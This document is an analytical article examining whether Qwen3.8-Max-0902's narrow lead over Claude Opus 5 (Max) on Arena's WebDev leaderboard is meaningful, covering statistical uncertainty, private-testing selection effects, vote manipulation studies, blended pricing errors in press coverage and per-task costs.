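Suppose the Qwen model truly beats Claude Opus 5 (Max) 50.4 percent of the time. Telling this from a coin toss requires a margin of error on the observed win rate smaller than 0.43 percentage points, the unrounded distance from 50 percent. For n battles with near-even odds, the margin is 0.98 divided by the square root of n, so about 51,500 battles are needed.

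All of these would have to be direct battles between the two models. With 51,500 battles, the observed rate would fall below the expected one about half the time, and the interval would then include 50 percent. An 80 percent chance of a clear result would require about 105,000 battles.

Qwen3.8-Max-0902 had 1,868 votes and Claude Opus 5 (Max) had 10,904, most of them from battles against other models. Those votes help measure the gap between the two, but each helps less than a vote from a direct battle. If the two models never met, each would need about 103,000 votes from evenly matched battles to detect a 3-point gap. Together that is more than half of the 391,241 votes the entire board had collected by 19 June.

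Collecting enough votes would also take a long time. Between the first full week of August and 6 September, Claude Opus 5 (Max) gained 6,875 votes, or about 1,700 a week. At that pace, 51,500 direct battles would take about 30 weeks, even if Arena paired the two models only with each other. Alibaba released the successor, Qwen4-Max, after about 11 weeks.

Larger gaps are far easier to confirm, because the number of battles needed falls with the square of the gap. A 17-point lead takes about 1,600 direct battles to confirm, and a 22-point lead about 960. Fable 5.1's 74-point gap takes fewer than 100. The leaderboard can quickly separate two models when voters clearly prefer one, but it would rarely gather enough votes to rank two nearly equal models before one of them is out of date.

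### Scores that move by more than three points

A model's score can also move by more than 3 points when the model itself has not changed. *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max Reaches #4 on Frontend Code Arena Leaderboard*, a Daily News item on the model's debut at the start of August, gives Claude Opus 5 (Max) 1,705 points. Later that week, Claude Opus 5 (Max) had 1,686, according to IT之家.

| Model | Start of August | 3–9 August | 2 September | 6 September |
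|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 1,705 | 1,686 | 1,688 | 1,688 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1,676 | 1,675 | 1,674 | 1,674 |
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | – | 1,670 | – | 1,661 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,668 | 1,667 | 1,669 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | – | – | 1,691 | 1,686 |

The figure of 1,705 is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a single brief item and implies a large fall of 19 points within days. However, the item's scores for the other two models are within a point of IT之家's. Claude Opus 5 (Max) had also joined the board only on 27 July and still had few votes, which could explain the fall.

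There is also other evidence of drift. Claude Opus 5 (High), the same model at a lower effort setting, lost 9 points in four weeks while its vote count doubled. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 lost 5 points in less than a week. A new model's score is most volatile in its first days, which is also when companies announce it. A model is also more likely to make the news as a leader if chance has raised its early score, so we should expect some decline afterwards.

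Part of the movement may come from the scale itself. Only the differences between scores matter, so all the scores could rise or fall together without any model gaining on another. Such a shift wouldn't affect the gaps between models, but those change too. Claude Opus 5 (Max) led Kimi K3 (Max) by 29 points at the start of August, by 11 a week later and by 14 in September. The last change, of three points, is as large as the Qwen model's lead.

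Arena also changes which votes it counts. On 12 July, according to its changelog, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's score on several boards, including Code Arena, using only votes cast on or after 1 July. The model had 1,654 points on 19 June and 1,630 in early August. This 24-point drop is eight times Qwen3.8-Max-0902's three-point lead, though other changes to the board may have contributed to it. When Arena overhauled its data processing in January 2026, it warned that scores based on fewer votes could fluctuate more.

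Under Arena's policy, if a company tests a model anonymously before release, the model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 joined the leaderboard on its launch day, so the policy probably applied to its score of 1,691.

Small movements like these can also cause confusion about the size of a lead. Reports differ on whether Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) entered the board 74 or 77 points ahead. Its score of 1,765 was 74 points above Qwen3.8-Max-0902, at 1,691, and 77 above Claude Opus 5 (Max), at 1,688, so the larger figure is most likely its lead over the older Anthropic model. The difference is small, since a 77-point lead means a 60.9 percent chance of winning a battle and a 74-point lead means 60.5 percent. By 6 September the two leads had nearly swapped, to 76 points over the Qwen model and 74 over Claude Opus 5 (Max), and GPT-6 Astra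 (Max) had already taken first place from Fable 5.1.

### What "first" can claim

Headlines such as Enterprise DNA's *Qwen3.8-Max-0902 tops Code Arena WebDev* were narrowly accurate, since the model had the highest estimated score on the board for less than a day. "Joint first" would have been a better description, because Arena's rule ranked it level with Claude Opus 5 (Max) and Kimi K3 (Max). On 2 September, the votes made it slightly more likely than not that Qwen3.8-Max-0902 built better web pages than Claude Opus 5 (Max), but they did not establish this, and four days later they made it slightly less likely than not.

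The figures of 6 September are much better evidence that the two models were close than that either was ahead. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 20 points in favour of Claude Opus 5 (Max) to 16 points in favour of Qwen3.8-Max-0902. In that range, the Qwen model would win between 47 and 52 percent of direct battles. Alibaba had good grounds for saying that Arena's voters liked its model's pages about as much as Claude's.

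## How a vote-based ranking can mislead

More votes narrow the intervals around the scores, but they do not help if a company chose its model because of lucky early votes, or if voters reward something other than a good web page. Most such problems would distort a score by only a few points. That matters little on most of the board but is enough to account for a three-point lead.

### Picking the best of several versions

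Arena lets companies test unreleased models under codenames. A company can enter several versions of a model, compare their scores and release the one that did best. Luck affects every score, and the highest one probably benefited from better luck than average.

Suppose a company tests ten versions that voters like equally well, and each score has a standard error of 6 points. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 9 points too high. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of versions tested. The last column below uses the snapshot's standard error on 6 September.

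| Equally good versions tested | Average overstatement, standard error 6 | Average overstatement, standard error 8.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 5 points |
| 3 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 27 | 12 points | 16 points |

In the best-known study of this problem, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, the company's text-chat board, using records of about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The paper discloses that several of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the board. To find private versions, they collected battles from the site early in 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google, and found none from university laboratories.

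*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a test in which two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena objected that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish only the higher of two scores benefits from the noise.

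The two sides disagree most about how much testing several versions of a model raises its score. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing twenty. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and it put the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

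Arena's figure is plausible. With 3,000 votes per version and ties as common as on the text board, the calculation used for the table gives about 12 points for the best of 50 versions. The simulated gains are larger because they also include real differences between versions. Arena argues that the purpose of testing is to find the version people like best. The part of the gain that comes from real differences is therefore not an error. But a gain of 11 points from luck alone is nearly four times Qwen3.8-Max-0902's lead over Claude Opus 5 (Max).

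Votes cast after the company has made its choice don't have this error, so it would disappear at once if Arena discarded the earlier votes. Arena says the error fades as new votes accumulate, which implies that it keeps the old ones. In the example above, a standard error of 6 points corresponds to about 3,350 votes. After another 2,000 votes, the 9-point error would still be almost 6 points, and it would take roughly 28,000 to bring it below one point. Claude Opus 5 (Max) had fewer than 11,000 votes in total on 6 September.

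### The votes behind a release-day score

Qwen3.8-Max-0902 almost certainly gathered the 1,000 votes it needed for a listing before its release, while competing under a codename in late August. The entire WebDev board collected about 1,800 votes a day from November 2025 to June 2026, so one new model could hardly have gathered 1,000 in the few hours after its launch.

Arena has let companies test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately since March 2024, when LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, published a policy allowing it (LMSYS, 2024). When Singh and colleagues called the testing of many versions an undisclosed practice, Arena pointed to this policy. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that companies could test several versions, so the old one had presumably left that unclear.

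Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes how companies can test unreleased versions of a model. Each version gets its own anonymous label and stays in battles until it has enough votes or the company withdraws it. Arena then gives the company the results and removes the version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. A company can therefore abandon a weak version only before releasing it.

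Companies can also have a score listed before a model's general release if they publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that it is identical to the tested one. Arena removes the score if the released model differs.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each company to perhaps three at a time. But the policy limits the number of versions only by the capacity of Arena's system, and it doesn't require companies to reveal how many they tried. LMArena explained in its help pages that the number varies by company and that only the released model's score goes on the public board.

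The main safeguard is the "preliminary" tag, which Arena introduced on 18 September 2025. A pre-tested model's score keeps the tag until the model has enough fresh votes. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had promised a similar mark for models from companies that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to stay until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The current tag is stricter because it applies regardless of how many versions were tested, but the policy no longer specifies how many votes are enough. King of Computer Media reported the snapshot's 1,691 points without warning that they might be preliminary.

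Neither Alibaba nor Arena has disclosed how many versions of the September model competed. If Alibaba tested just two equally good versions and released the one with the higher score, that score would have been about 5 points too high on average, which is more than the model's lead. Alibaba may have tested only one version, or chosen which to release for other reasons.

The later votes provide a weak check for selection. If the snapshot had 1,000 votes at its debut, the next 868 must have implied a score of about 1,680 to bring the overall score down to 1,686. That would be about 11 points below its debut score, a drop that selection would produce. But the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so chance explains it just as well. The August model's score, by contrast, barely moved in its first five weeks.

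Claude Opus 5 (Max)'s score was less exposed to this error by September, because the model had been receiving votes on the board for five weeks. The 2 September ranking compared a Qwen3.8-Max-0902 score based largely or entirely on pre-release votes with a Claude score that included many votes cast after release.

### Training for what voters like

A company can also raise a model's score by training it on the kinds of requests Arena's users make and the answers they prefer. New votes don't remove this gain, because the new voters prefer the same kinds of answers.

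Access to Arena's data makes such training easier. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the data from Chatbot Arena and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. Companies gained more data by entering more versions, and Arena also showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3 percent.

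Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9 percent of battles, not the 8.8 percent it said the paper implied. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's share for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

Past requests are useful because users repeat them. About 7 percent of the requests from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. To see how much a model could gain from training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training material came from Arena. An AI model then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena.

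| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The models' win rate more than doubled while their general knowledge slipped a little, so they had become better at Arena's requests but not better all round. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result isn't evidence about scores on the live board. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on models that hadn't been trained this way for the experiment, and it might not hold for models that had. The experiment makes a large gain on the live board plausible but doesn't measure it.

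A company can also enter a version built to please voters. Meta did this in 2025 with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the version Meta released for download, and promised to tighten its rules. Nothing suggests that Alibaba did the same with the September snapshot.

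Alibaba trained the August model with a reward system that scored rendered pages, and it tracked progress with an in-house test much like Code Arena WebDev. That is a sensible way to build a model for web design, and also a good way to raise its leaderboard score. Arena shares conversation data with companies whose unreleased models it tests, so Alibaba probably also had some real requests to learn from, though it hasn't said whether it used them. If the reward system rewarded appearance but not secure code, the model could have gained votes without becoming safer to use.

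On the text leaderboard, Arena tries to separate style from substance by estimating how much voters favour features such as longer answers and heavier formatting, then subtracting the effect. Companies sometimes quote the unadjusted ranking instead. Alibaba Cloud did so for the earlier Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, which was sixth in the table "without style control". It wrongly described that table as independent of response style, when style still affects the unadjusted ranking.

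Arena's changelog records no style correction for the WebDev board. Arena stopped applying one to its search board in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. Web pages would need their own correction, and it is hard to say what it should remove, because Arena asks voters to consider design and taste, and an attractive page is part of what most users want. But without a correction, readers can't tell how much of Qwen's or Claude's score comes from colours and animation and how much from pages that work better.

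### Manipulated and unrepresentative votes

Arena hides the models' names, but people who can guess which model built a page can vote for their favourite regardless of quality. Several groups have studied how much such votes could change the rankings on Arena's text leaderboard.

Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that a model could move by up to five places if careless or hostile users cast 10 percent of the votes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, used an offline simulation to estimate that altering the ranking would take about a thousand votes. Min and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a few hundred could be enough.

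Even when every vote is honest, the top two models can be so close that a few votes decide which comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing two votes from a set of about 57,000 from Chatbot Arena changed which model came first. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the votes that mattered most. Removing two votes at random would almost never have that effect.

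The September result was similarly fragile. With 1,868 votes, turning about eight of the snapshot's wins into losses would lower its score by three points. With 1,000 votes, changing four or five would be enough. A few friends who all liked one model's designs could have cast that many votes without trying to influence the ranking.

Arena's defences against manipulation include protection against bots, limits on votes from one internet address and the detection of malicious users, according to Singh and colleagues. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on some of its defences. In July 2025 Arena reported that its filter for heavily repeated requests removed around 10 percent of votes, and that under 4 percent of votes came from conversations in which users tried to find out a model's identity. These measures make a campaign of hundreds of votes harder, but they can do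 little about eight votes, which are too few to form a pattern. There is no evidence that anyone manipulated the votes on Qwen3.8-Max-0902.

A larger problem may be that Arena's users are self-selected. Singh and colleagues found that the users of the text leaderboard change over time. Requests in Russian rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024, while those in Chinese reached 16.4 percent in March 2024 and fell to 6.2 percent by January 2025. Topics were also uneven in one set of 33,000 conversations, which included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

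A small group with distinct tastes could produce the whole three-point lead. If a tenth of voters chose the Qwen model's page over Claude's in 54 percent of battles, and everyone else were evenly split, the Qwen model would win 50.4 percent of battles overall. The lead would vanish if that group stopped voting, even if neither model had changed. Arena hasn't published a breakdown of the WebDev voters behind this result, so outsiders can't check for such a group.

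Retired models can cause a related distortion. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had all but stopped appearing in battles, though Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation, the order of four models changed when one of them was retired before users' requests shifted to a different kind of task. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Retirements probably had little effect on the September result, because the models closest to the top had all joined recently and were still collecting votes.

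### Arena's customers

Arena earns money from the companies it ranks. In *LMArena*, a company profile for Contrary Research, Zhang names AI developers as Arena's main customers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They use Arena for publicity and to test models confidentially before release, which helps them choose among what Zhang calls "dozens of internal options". Arena began as a university project and raised $100 million from investors in May 2025.

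This gives Arena a reason to keep private testing generous, so its business interests could affect the ranking even if it never altered a vote. Its customers value private testing, which can also inflate a score. A limit of three versions or a public record of every test would make the leaderboard more trustworthy but probably make the service less attractive.

Arena says it applies the same rules to every company and model, and that it ranks only publicly released models with longer-term support. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it said any company could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that any sign of favouritism would devalue what Arena sells, because its paid tests use the same voting system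 as the public board.

That argument has some merit, but equal rules still favour companies that can afford to build many versions. Outsiders can check only part of the process. Arena publishes the code for its calculations and a fraction of its data, but Singh and colleagues found that Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so outsiders can't use that data to count a company's private versions.

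There is no evidence that Arena's business interests helped Qwen3.8-Max-0902. Zhang lists Anthropic among Arena's main customers and mentions Alibaba as one of the open-model developers that gain visibility from the leaderboard. Favouritism towards the main customers would therefore more likely have helped Anthropic's Claude.

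## How the prices compare

Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Alibaba charges $2 and $6 for Qwen3.8-Max-0902 in its Singapore region. At least two reports on the September ranking gave Claude's input price as $20, but that figure is Arena's blended price. The comparable figure for the Qwen model is its blended price of $5, not its input price of $2.

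Input tokens are the text a model reads, including the request, the files it opens and its own earlier work. Output tokens are the text it writes, including its reasoning. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and stored, and the provider charges less when the model reads it again.

| Price per million tokens | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude's price divided by Qwen's |
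|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2 | $5 | 2.5 |
| Cached input | $0.25 | $0.50 | 2 |
| Output | $6 | $25 | 4.2 |
| Arena's blended price | $5 | $20 | 4 |

Claude therefore costs two to about four times as much per token. Comparing $20 with $2 gives a factor of ten, which is wrong for every kind of token.

### How $20 became an input price

Arena's announcement on 2 September gave the snapshot's price as "a blended $5/MToken". On the same scale, Claude Opus 5 costs $20 and Kimi K3 costs $12, and King of Computer Media correctly called both figures blended averages. Wedelek and Enterprise DNA both mistakenly compared the $20 with Alibaba's separate input and output prices. Enterprise DNA's headline puts the Qwen model at "roughly a quarter of Opus 5's price", which is right for the blended prices, but the $2 and $20 in the article's text would make it a tenth of the price.

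Arena's own wording may have contributed. A help page last updated in March (Arena, 2026) describes the leaderboard's price column as "Input/Output Price per Million Tokens" and doesn't mention an average. A reader who saw a single number there could easily have taken it for the input price.

Arena also uses a clearer label, "Blended price $/M (3:1)". This confirms the weights but not their order, so the order has to be inferred from the prices. One part input to three parts output gives exactly the published figures:

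$$\text{Qwen: } \frac{2 + 3 \times 6}{4} = 5 \qquad\qquad \text{Claude: } \frac{5 + 3 \times 25}{4} = 20$$

The same weights also fit the prices of two other Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later in September, costs $4 and $20. Claude Fable 5 should cost $10 and $50, because Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as half its price.

| Model | Input and output price | One part input, three parts output | Three parts input, one part output | Arena's figure |
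|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | $2 and $6 | $5 | $3 | $5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 and $25 | $20 | $10 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $16 | $8 | $16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 and $50 | $40 | $20 | $40 |

An older entry looks like an exception. In June, Arena showed Qwen3.7-Max at $3.13, half the $6.25 calculated from its list prices of $2.50 and $7.50. Arena had probably used a half-price offer.

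Other sites use "3:1" to mean three parts input to one part output, which is the opposite order. *Claude Opus 5*, a page of measurements by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, groups models by a price blended this way. With those weights, the Qwen model costs $3 and Claude costs $10, so Claude costs 3.3 times as much instead of 4 times.

Neither blend looks much like the work of a coding agent, which rereads its files and its own history at every step. Across Artificial Analysis's tests, Qwen3.8-Max-0902 wrote about 1 token for every 100 it read, and Claude Opus 5 (Max) wrote about 1.4. Arena's blend uses 300 output tokens for every 100 input tokens. The two models' prices differ most on output, so Arena's weighting makes the Qwen model look cheaper relative to Claude than it would be in such work.

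Artificial Analysis now also publishes a blend of seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output. It comes to $1.18 for the Qwen model and $3.85 for Claude, again a ratio of 3.3.

### The best score at each price

Arena plots the models' scores against their blended prices and highlights every model that no other model outscores at the same price or less. These models form the Pareto frontier.

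On 5 June, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most expensive model on Arena's WebDev frontier, with 1,567 points at $20. By 19 June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1,593 points at $3.65. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped off the frontier because GLM-5.2 scored higher at less than a fifth of the price.

Claude Fable 5 was at the top of the June frontier, with 1,654 points at $40. It cost eleven times as much as GLM-5.2 and led it by 61 points, which means voters would prefer its page in about 59 percent of battles between the two. A small IBM model was at the bottom of the frontier, with 1,201 points at 9 cents.

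Before Qwen3.8-Max-0902 arrived, the three leading models should all have been on the frontier, because each offered a slightly higher score for a higher price. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 outscored all three and matched the lowest of their prices, so it changed the frontier more than its 3-point lead might suggest.

| Model | Blended price | Score on 2 September | On the frontier before | On the frontier after |
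|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | $5 | 1,691 | – | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $5 | 1,669 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | $12 | 1,674 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | $20 | 1,688 | Yes | No |

财联社 reported that the snapshot had "slain" every model priced above $5. That was true on the day, but it follows from the snapshot's first place, because the highest-scoring model always removes every more expensive model from the frontier.

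The frontier doesn't account for margins of error, so the result was as fragile as the lead. Claude Fable 5.1, at $40, joined the frontier within a day. By 6 September, Claude Opus 5 (Max) had edged back ahead of the snapshot. That would have returned it to the frontier at four times the snapshot's price, unless the new leader, GPT-6 Astra, had a blended price of $20 or less.

The sturdier finding is that a model at $5 scored about as well as models at $12 and $20.

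The WebDev chart plots token prices, so it also doesn't show how many tokens a model uses. Claude Opus 5 costs $20 on Arena's blend at every effort setting, although it uses many more tokens at "Max" than at "Low". Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports an approximately eightfold difference in output tokens between those settings on GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

### Regional prices and discounts

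Alibaba's prices depend on where its servers process the request. King of Computer Media found that Alibaba charges $2 for input and $6 for output in Singapore, but $1.65 and $4.951 in most other regions, about 17 percent less. At the lower rates, the blended price is $4.13, and Claude costs 4.8 times as much.

The same article cautioned that separate pricing for the snapshot was not yet settled, but Artificial Analysis still listed the snapshot at $2 and $6 after Alibaba had released its successor. The August model had the same prices, so customers paid nothing extra for the September update.

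Caching affects cost more than region does for a model that works in many steps. Alibaba charged $0.25 per million cached input tokens for the August model, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Artificial Analysis lists a cache discount of 88 percent for the September snapshot, which matches that price after rounding. Enterprise DNA mentions cached input "as low as $0.17", which may be a separate regional rate, since it is about a tenth of the $1.65 regional price.

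Anthropic charges $0.50 per million tokens to read from Claude Opus 5's cache and $6.25 per million to store new text there for five minutes, a quarter more than it charges for ordinary input. Customers can also pay double the normal prices for a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the usual speed.

### The price of one website

Suppose a model builds a website in 40 steps and reads an average of 50,000 tokens at each one, mostly its own earlier work. It reads 2 million tokens in total. If 90 percent of them come from the cache and the model writes 60,000 tokens, the bill looks like this:

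| | Tokens | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,800,000 | $0.45 | $0.90 |
| New input | 200,000 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Output | 60,000 | $0.36 | $1.50 |
| Total | | $1.21 | $3.40 |

Claude costs 2.8 times as much here, rather than 4 times, because most of the tokens are cached input, where the price gap is smallest. These totals exclude fees for writing to the cache. If Anthropic charged $6.25 per million tokens for all new input, Claude's total would rise to $3.65.

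The example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. If the Qwen model needed 2.8 times as many tokens of every kind, it would cost as much as Claude. But extra steps mostly add cached input, the cheapest kind. If only the cached input grew, the Qwen model could use almost six times as much of it before it cost as much as Claude.

That margin depends on caching. Without it, the Qwen model would cost $4.36 and Claude would cost $11.50. A developer who used Claude with caching would pay less than one who used the Qwen model without it. Caching can fail when software changes the beginning of the conversation at every step, because a cache can generally reuse only text that is identical from the start.

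### What the models cost in tests

Artificial Analysis runs models through a set of demanding tasks and calculates the average cost per task. Its results for the August model show why a lower token price doesn't guarantee a lower bill. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Alibaba had cut its input and output prices by a fifth compared with Qwen3.7-Max and halved the price of cached input. Yet the cost per task more than doubled, from $0.53 to $1.14. (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives $0.54 and $1.13.)

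On GDPval-AA, the new model took 64 steps per task, while its predecessor took 14. The test sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the first part is processed 64 times, the next part 63 times, and so on. If every step added the same amount of text, going from 14 steps to 64 would multiply the input by about 20, but the measured increase was 15 times.

Kimi K3's blended price on Arena's price chart is 2.4 times that of Qwen3.8-Max, but Kimi K3 cost $0.86 per task, about 25 percent less than Qwen3.8-Max.

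Claude Opus 5 (Max) cost $2.03 per task in July, so the August Qwen model cost about 44 percent less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 (Max) averaged 103 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, a different test of office work, compared with 55 for Claude Opus 4.8. The figure can't be compared directly with Qwen's 64 because the tasks differ, but it shows that Alibaba's model isn't the only one with long runs.

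Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder and has tested the September snapshot on it. Both models became far more expensive to run, and the gap between them nearly closed:

| | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | Claude Opus 5 (Max) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per task | $10.03 | $11.82 |
| Average time per task | 43.3 minutes | 25.5 minutes |
| Input tokens, all tests | 14.6 billion | 9.33 billion |
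| Output tokens, all tests | 151 million | 128 million |

The Qwen model cost only 15 percent less per task than Claude, although its tokens cost between a quarter and half as much. It processed 56 percent more input text, based on the input total that Artificial Analysis gives for Claude, and produced 18 percent more output. The two runs may differ slightly, since one used version 4.1 of a programming test and the other used version 4.0.

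Those extra tokens explain only part of Qwen's lost price advantage. If both models had drawn the same share of their input from the cache, whatever that share was, Claude's total bill would have been about 1.7 times Qwen's, but its measured cost per task was only 1.2 times as high. Qwen may have gotten less of its input from the cache, and the way Artificial Analysis weights its tests could also account for some of the difference. The published totals don't show which matters more.

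The Qwen snapshot cost $1.79 less per task than Claude but took about 18 minutes longer. That saving is not worth the delay if an employee is waiting for the result, but it is reasonable if the work runs overnight. Claude also scored higher on the index.

### What users' own tasks cost

Arena also measures costs on its Agent Arena board, where people give models their own tasks. It divides each session into tasks and counts at most the first three, because later tasks cost more as the conversation grows. It then reports the median cost per task. Arena compares a median task to building a simple website front end over several minutes, so these figures are the closest available to the cost of the work behind the WebDev ranking.

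On 13 August, Arena (2026) put the median cost at $0.38 for Qwen3.8-Max, $1.78 for Claude Opus 5 (High) and $3.31 for Claude Opus 5 (Max). These figures are for the August model, not the September snapshot. They give the Qwen model a much larger advantage than the other comparisons do:

| Comparison | Qwen | Claude Opus 5 (Max) | Claude's cost divided by Qwen's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website example, equal tokens | $1.21 | $3.40 | 2.8 |
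| Artificial Analysis, July and August | $1.14 (August model) | $2.03 | 1.8 |
| Agent Arena, 13 August | $0.38 (August model) | $3.31 | 8.7 |
| Artificial Analysis, harder index | $10.03 (September snapshot) | $11.82 | 1.2 |

Token prices alone can't explain a ratio of 8.7, because even output tokens cost only 4.2 times as much from Anthropic. Claude at its highest effort setting probably used at least twice as many tokens as the Qwen model on a typical task. That is plausible for short jobs, where a model can do a lot of reasoning before it writes a simple page. But on Artificial Analysis's long tasks, the Qwen model used more tokens.

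The methods also differ. A few very expensive tasks can raise an average considerably but have little effect on a median. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tasks, but Agent Arena's users bring their own, so one model may receive harder requests than another. The Agent Arena figures are the better guide for someone who wants a landing page. The harder index is more relevant to someone who wants an agent to work on a large project for an hour, and by that measure there is little reason to choose the Qwen model for its price.

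Arena reports that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice. They may take more steps to answer, or users may need to ask for more corrections. A test with a fixed set of tasks would usually miss the second cause, since no user requests changes.

Effort settings can also make a large difference to price. Claude Opus 5 (High) cost 46 percent less per task than Claude Opus 5 (Max) and scored slightly higher on Agent Arena. Claude Opus 5 (High) and Qwen3.8-Max were both on that board's price-performance frontier, but Claude Opus 5 (Max) was not. On Code Arena WebDev, the "High" setting was 27 points behind "Max" on 6 September. A customer who accepted that lower score might close much of the price gap with the Qwen model while still using an Anthropic model.

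### Price changes after September

Anthropic soon narrowed the price gap. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, a fifth less than Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*. The price of cache reads fell by 60 percent to $0.20, below the $0.25 that Alibaba charges for the Qwen snapshot.

At these prices the website example costs $2.36, about twice the Qwen model's $1.21. Anthropic also says that Claude Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task and estimates a total saving of about 40 percent on typical work, which would bring the website's cost down to about $2.04. The Qwen model would then lose its price advantage if it used 1.7 times the tokens in the example, instead of 2.8 times.

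Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks models on users' real coding tasks and plots the results against median cost per task. On 22 November, the chart's frontier ran from a GPT-6 Luna entry at $0.01 to Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) at $33.11, and included neither Qwen3.8-Max-0902 nor Claude Opus 5. For everyday use, Arena suggested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (High), at $2.17 per task. Alibaba's newer Qwen4-Max was on the leaderboard but not on the cost chart, because too few of its sessions had a measured cost.

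## Checking the result against other tests and your own work

Qwen3.8-Max-0902 did much worse on a broad independent test than on the web-design board. Artificial Analysis gives it 34 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and gives Claude Opus 5 (Max) 44. Most other published results are for the August model, and Alibaba compares it with an older Claude in its own tables.

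| Test | Who ran it | Qwen version | Qwen's score | Claude version | Claude's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | Artificial Analysis | September snapshot | 34 | Opus 5 (Max) | 44 |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | Artificial Analysis | August model | 1,739 | Opus 5 (Max) | 1,846 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | Alibaba | August model | 67.7 | Opus 4.8 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Alibaba; Claude's score from Artificial Analysis | August model | 86.6 | Opus 4.8 | 84.6 |

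Artificial Analysis shows no effort setting for the September snapshot. It ran the August model with reasoning switched on, and that model reasons at its highest setting by default. Alibaba's table gives no effort setting for Opus 4.8.

### What the Intelligence Index measures

None of the nine tests asks a model for a web page and then asks people whether they like it. Artificial Analysis describes them in its methodology for version 5.0.1:

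| Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produces business documents from thousands of project files | 15% |
| FrontierCode | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Completes scientific work through a command line | 15% |
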